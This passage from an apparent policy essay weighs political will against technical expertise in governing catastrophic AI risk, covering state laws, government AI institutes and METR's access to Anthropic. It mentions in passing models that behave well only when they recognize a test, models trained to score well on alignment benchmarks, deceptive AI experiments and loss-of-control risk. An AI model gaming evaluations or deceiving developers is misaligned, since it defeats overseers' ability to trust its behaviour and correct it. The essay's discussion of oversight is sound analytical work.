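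If Edelman is right, some attention to catastrophic risk should have a negative weight. A declaration could delay a binding law by calming voters and persuading legislators that the problem is being handled. Suppose a voluntary pledge has a 10% chance of becoming the model for a law that would not otherwise have passed, and a 15% chance of preventing one that would have. On balance, the pledge makes a law less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues have a similar worry about age limits for chatbots.

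Edelman's argument applies to statutes as well as declarations, so counting only measures with legal force doesn't answer it. The antitrust laws had penalties, and so does SB 53, but its $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The incident reports and internal risk assessments that companies send to the state are exempt from public records requests. There are good security reasons for the exemption, but because of it voters can't easily tell whether the law is working.

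Engine reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar earlier efforts, endorsed the Illinois bill, describing it as a way for a few large states to set a standard for the whole country. Edelman's theory would explain the endorsement as support for a law that places little burden on the company and reassures everyone else. But a company might also prefer one demanding standard to several conflicting ones, and the Illinois law is the strictest of the three.

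So far, reassurance has not ended the pressure for more rules. New York enacted a law after California did, and Illinois then enacted one with audits. On Edelman's account, demand should have faded after the first symbolic victory. The test is imperfect because the states have different voters, and three laws in less than a year could all come from the same burst of concern.

More direct evidence should come from California, where the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized yearly summaries of serious incidents starting in January 2027. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. An empty first summary could mean that there were no serious incidents or that companies didn't report them, and only an official with the power and skill to check could tell which.

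## Whether attention without expertise should count

A headcount counts every official equally, whether or not they have seen how AI companies monitor their models. But an official who receives an incident summary that lists no incidents needs to know what the company could have left out. One who has never seen the monitoring might take the summary as good news, while one who has would ask what the monitoring can detect.

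The expertise needed also depends on the task. Understanding the risk takes the least training, but people in politics often lack even that. The head of CeSIA took part in a French Senate seminar on AI "alignment", found that the speakers all meant different things by the word, and now prefers to describe concrete experiments. Drafting a rule takes a lawyer who can define a dangerous model narrowly enough to exclude ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

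Testing a model takes engineers with the right skills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, about evaluators who test a model without its harness, the software that lets it carry out tasks. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so these evaluators may underestimate what the model can do.

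Enforcing a duty takes someone who can find the flaws in a company's account of its own safety. In May 2026, reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, decided that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and the reviewers thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. An official without their training might have seen a published report with data in it and recorded that the company had met its duty.

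People who work on other areas of AI policy have some of these skills. A lawyer who wrote a deepfake law could probably draft an incident-reporting rule, but couldn't tell whether a model had behaved well only because it recognized a test. Growth in the wider field is therefore likely to help more with drafting than with testing. If AI policy as a whole doubles in size, catastrophic risk's share of attention may halve even as good drafters become easier to find.

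### The argument that political will is scarcer

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that expertise is not the main thing missing. It starts from the claim that companies and governments already know of useful safety measures that they don't apply. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' risk management, and Anthropic has the highest score, 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice in every area would score 59%, which is 24 points higher, without any new ideas. The other 41 points would require practices that no company has adopted yet, some of which may need research.

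The post's author then blames this inaction on low awareness, estimating that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The post's scale for policymakers has four levels. Those at Level 0 are merely aware that serious people are worried, those at Level 1 are convinced, those at Level 2 actively push for safety, and those at Level 3 push for it even at some sacrifice.

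At least a third of the policymakers the author has met in international forums were below Level 0. According to a footnote, the roughly three members of Congress at Level 3 include Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, and there may be others. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring tests of advanced models for loss of control.

Finally, the author argues that the field puts too little effort into changing this, as the shortage of advocates and the thinly "covered" institutions suggest. The author concludes that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research.

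The estimates of awareness come mostly from one author's meetings, and that author has a declared interest in advocacy. The author also founded ML4Good, a training program that the post presents as a success, with about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now working at places such as the EU AI Office and the British government's AI institute.

A commenter who finds the levels uneven proposes eight instead, which separate private agreement from public statements and put politicians who win over their colleagues at the top. The author agrees that this is better. Both scales measure conviction and effort but not skill, so a senator could reach the top of either without being able to tell a good safety test from a bad one. That may be fine if the senator's staff can.

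### Objections and replies

The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that governments which act now will lock in the wrong rules. The post replies that the disagreement is mainly about the size of the danger, because if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far worse than a flawed law. This answer is incomplete, because a greater danger makes a good law more valuable but also makes a bad law that blocks a better one more harmful. The reply is more convincing for rules that are easy to revise, such as a duty to report incidents.

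Some people who take the danger seriously also give Ball's worry some support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of loss-of-control risk is nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. In Cotra's view, people are talking about auditing companies before there is a standard to audit them against.

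The head of CeSIA gave a fair response to this when another commenter doubted that current best practices are enough. The reply was that incident reports and outside tests produce the data that would show whether those practices are enough, and that companies are reluctant to produce evidence that could justify constraining them. That is a good case for transparency rules now, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide this year whether a particular model is safe.

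Another objection, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that raising awareness without concrete proposals can backfire by encouraging people to race or to found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The post answers that advocates now have proposals, including support for the EU's Code of Practice and for state laws. But officials who become worried don't necessarily adopt those proposals. The post itself reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to cyberattacks, the EU mainly responded by pushing for technological sovereignty, and safety seemed to fall even lower among its priorities.

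Advocates may also lose access if officials stop seeing them as neutral experts. The author felt this pressure at CeSIA and suggests that some groups should work inside institutions while others campaign outside. Mature policy fields do this, but it is harder in a country like France, where the author thinks perhaps five people meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. The author now calls that a mistake, though not an urgent one to fix, since the website is mostly meant to help CeSIA gain access.

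Perhaps policymakers have heard the argument and rejected it. Ball reported after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that many people in global policy see artificial general intelligence as an American imperialist idea and find talk of it slightly discrediting. The author replies that Ball still changed some minds there with a report in hand, and that distrust of American companies is a reason to send independent advocates rather than write more papers. But that report was itself research, and the author uses a paper on AI agents that turn against their users' interests in every presentation to policymakers, which suggests that advocates depend on researchers more than the post's title implies.

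The objection that has held up best is that events will raise political will anyway. The post argues that a crisis changes policy only if officials already understand it, and that experts themselves disagreed within days about whether an experiment showing deceptive AI was a warning. That is plausible, but a few months after the post appeared, the September warnings from inside Anthropic alarmed more of Congress than years of meetings seem to have done. Advocates may have made Congress more receptive to those warnings. Even so, a newly worried Congress needs people who can tell it what to do, so expertise is scarcer now than when the post appeared.

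### Staff and powers of government institutes

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI has an interest in saying so, since it is a research organization that trains people for AI policy jobs, and a record 74 people took its three-month fellowship in 2025. Its claim is compatible with CeSIA's, because a country can have many researchers in think tanks and few in the offices that test models or enforce laws.

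Britain has the most technical expertise of the three governments that matter most here. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report from DSIT, the technology department that runs it. McAleese's count of governance staff includes only 85 FTEs across the British, American and European bodies, because technical staff are counted separately. The institute also has direct access to political power through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who it says is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

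The institute lacks legal force. It sees unreleased models through agreements with the major developers, and a developer that stopped cooperating would not be breaking a safety law. Its staff also need money for computing. In July 2026, the institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking abilities and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A hundred engineers with a small computing budget could therefore falsely reassure a government.

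The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the department gave it the job of making voluntary testing agreements with companies. CAISI has had an unsettled year, and in April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that it was about to get a new director, Chris Fall. One commenter on the CeSIA post recommends that Americans call their representatives to ask for more CAISI funding, which would use political will to pay for expertise.

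The EU AI Office has the opposite problem from the British institute, because it has strong legal powers but needs staff who can judge whether a company's safety measures work. It gets some outside help, including from CeSIA, which is working with it on tests for harmful manipulation. The head of CeSIA fears that the office could still impose no meaningful penalties, even on companies that plainly break the rules, if European politicians don't care enough to back it. The Commission has rarely used its strongest powers over social media companies under the Digital Services Act.

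### What outside evaluators can see

Skilled people can't assess a company's safety from its press releases. AI companies now give outsiders much more access than they once did. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. METR's arrangements in 2026 gave it much more access than that, as the table shows.

| METR's work | What its staff could see | What the company could withhold |
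|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March | Companies' most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and non-public information | Any non-public information it did not approve for release |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal report | The whole review, or any part of it |
| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August–October | Internal data, and about 15 interviews with staff | Any non-public information |
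| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in predefined sensitive categories |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The second comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

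Anthropic removed much more from the third. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, though they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report may rest on better evidence than an intact one, even though readers can't check that evidence.

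For the fourth arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space. It cannot veto what they publish, but as EconoTimes notes, it decides which information falls into the sensitive categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes owning no equity in the company. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and no law requires it to let these six in.

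A small group with this access can achieve a lot. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and within a month a committee of the British House of Commons was asking the company about the report.

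The committee wanted to know why Anthropic had redacted so much. In a reply dated December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee was willing to act and METR had the expertise, but Anthropic controlled the evidence.

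Funding for testing is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If they spend it evenly, that is at least $400 million a year, more than five times what everyone in McAleese's governance table might cost. Most of this money will presumably pay for people who test models, so it won't do much about a shortage of people who can draft or enforce laws. There are also no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

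### When each skill depends on the others

An expert adds little where nobody will act, and a willing legislator adds little where nobody can draft a rule or test a model. The simplest way to represent this is to multiply the two:

value = E × W

Here E is the number of experts and W is the number of legislators willing to act. One more expert adds W, and one more willing legislator adds E. The table applies this to two invented countries.

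| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (E) | 20 | 2 |
| Willing legislators (W) | 1 | 10 |
| Headcount | 21 | 12 |
| Value | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from one more expert | 1 | 10 |
| Gain from one more willing legislator | 20 | 2 |

By headcount, Country B is more neglected. An expert who moves there for that reason adds 10 instead of the 1 they would add in A. But an advocate who can win over one legislator in either country would make a bad mistake by choosing B, adding 2 there instead of 20 in A. Excluding everyone without expertise makes this mistake more tempting, because B then appears to have a tenth as many people as A. It is better to count experts and willing legislators separately than to decide whether the legislators should count.

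The same formula gives a rough check on CeSIA's argument about advocates. Suppose the value of American AI governance is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates. Splitting the same people equally, instead of 3.6 to 1, would then produce 48% more value. That supports the author's suggestion of one advocate per researcher. The author's other figure, three advocates per researcher, would be right only if a 1% increase in advocates did three times as much good as a 1% increase in researchers.

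The advantage of adding advocates can disappear quickly. If an alarming event raises the number of willing legislators in Country A from 1 to 30, one more expert there is worth 30, while one more willing legislator is still worth 20. An advocate who had spent years in A would then do more good by finding another expert than by finding another willing legislator.

Multiplying attention by expertise exaggerates the problem for a country with no experts of its own, because its legislators can copy a law from elsewhere, as New York's and Illinois's partly did from California's. If Country B can borrow the equivalent of eight experts' work, its value rises from 20 to 100, and one more willing legislator adds 10 instead of 2. Borrowing works best for drafting laws. A regulator can't copy another country's test results for a model that only the developer has seen, so the formula should include access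 as a third factor, since attention and expertise achieve nothing without it.

The head of CeSIA expects political will to become even scarcer relative to research, because AI can speed up research but can't build agreement between people. Whether that follows depends on how AI helps. If it makes every expert ten times as productive, another expert and another willing legislator both become ten times as valuable, and the choice between them doesn't change. If AI does the work without experts, it adds to the supply of expertise, and only the legislator becomes more valuable. AI may take over drafting in this way fairly soon. Testing whether an AI system deceives its developers is harder to hand over, because someone would have to check the AI that ran the test.
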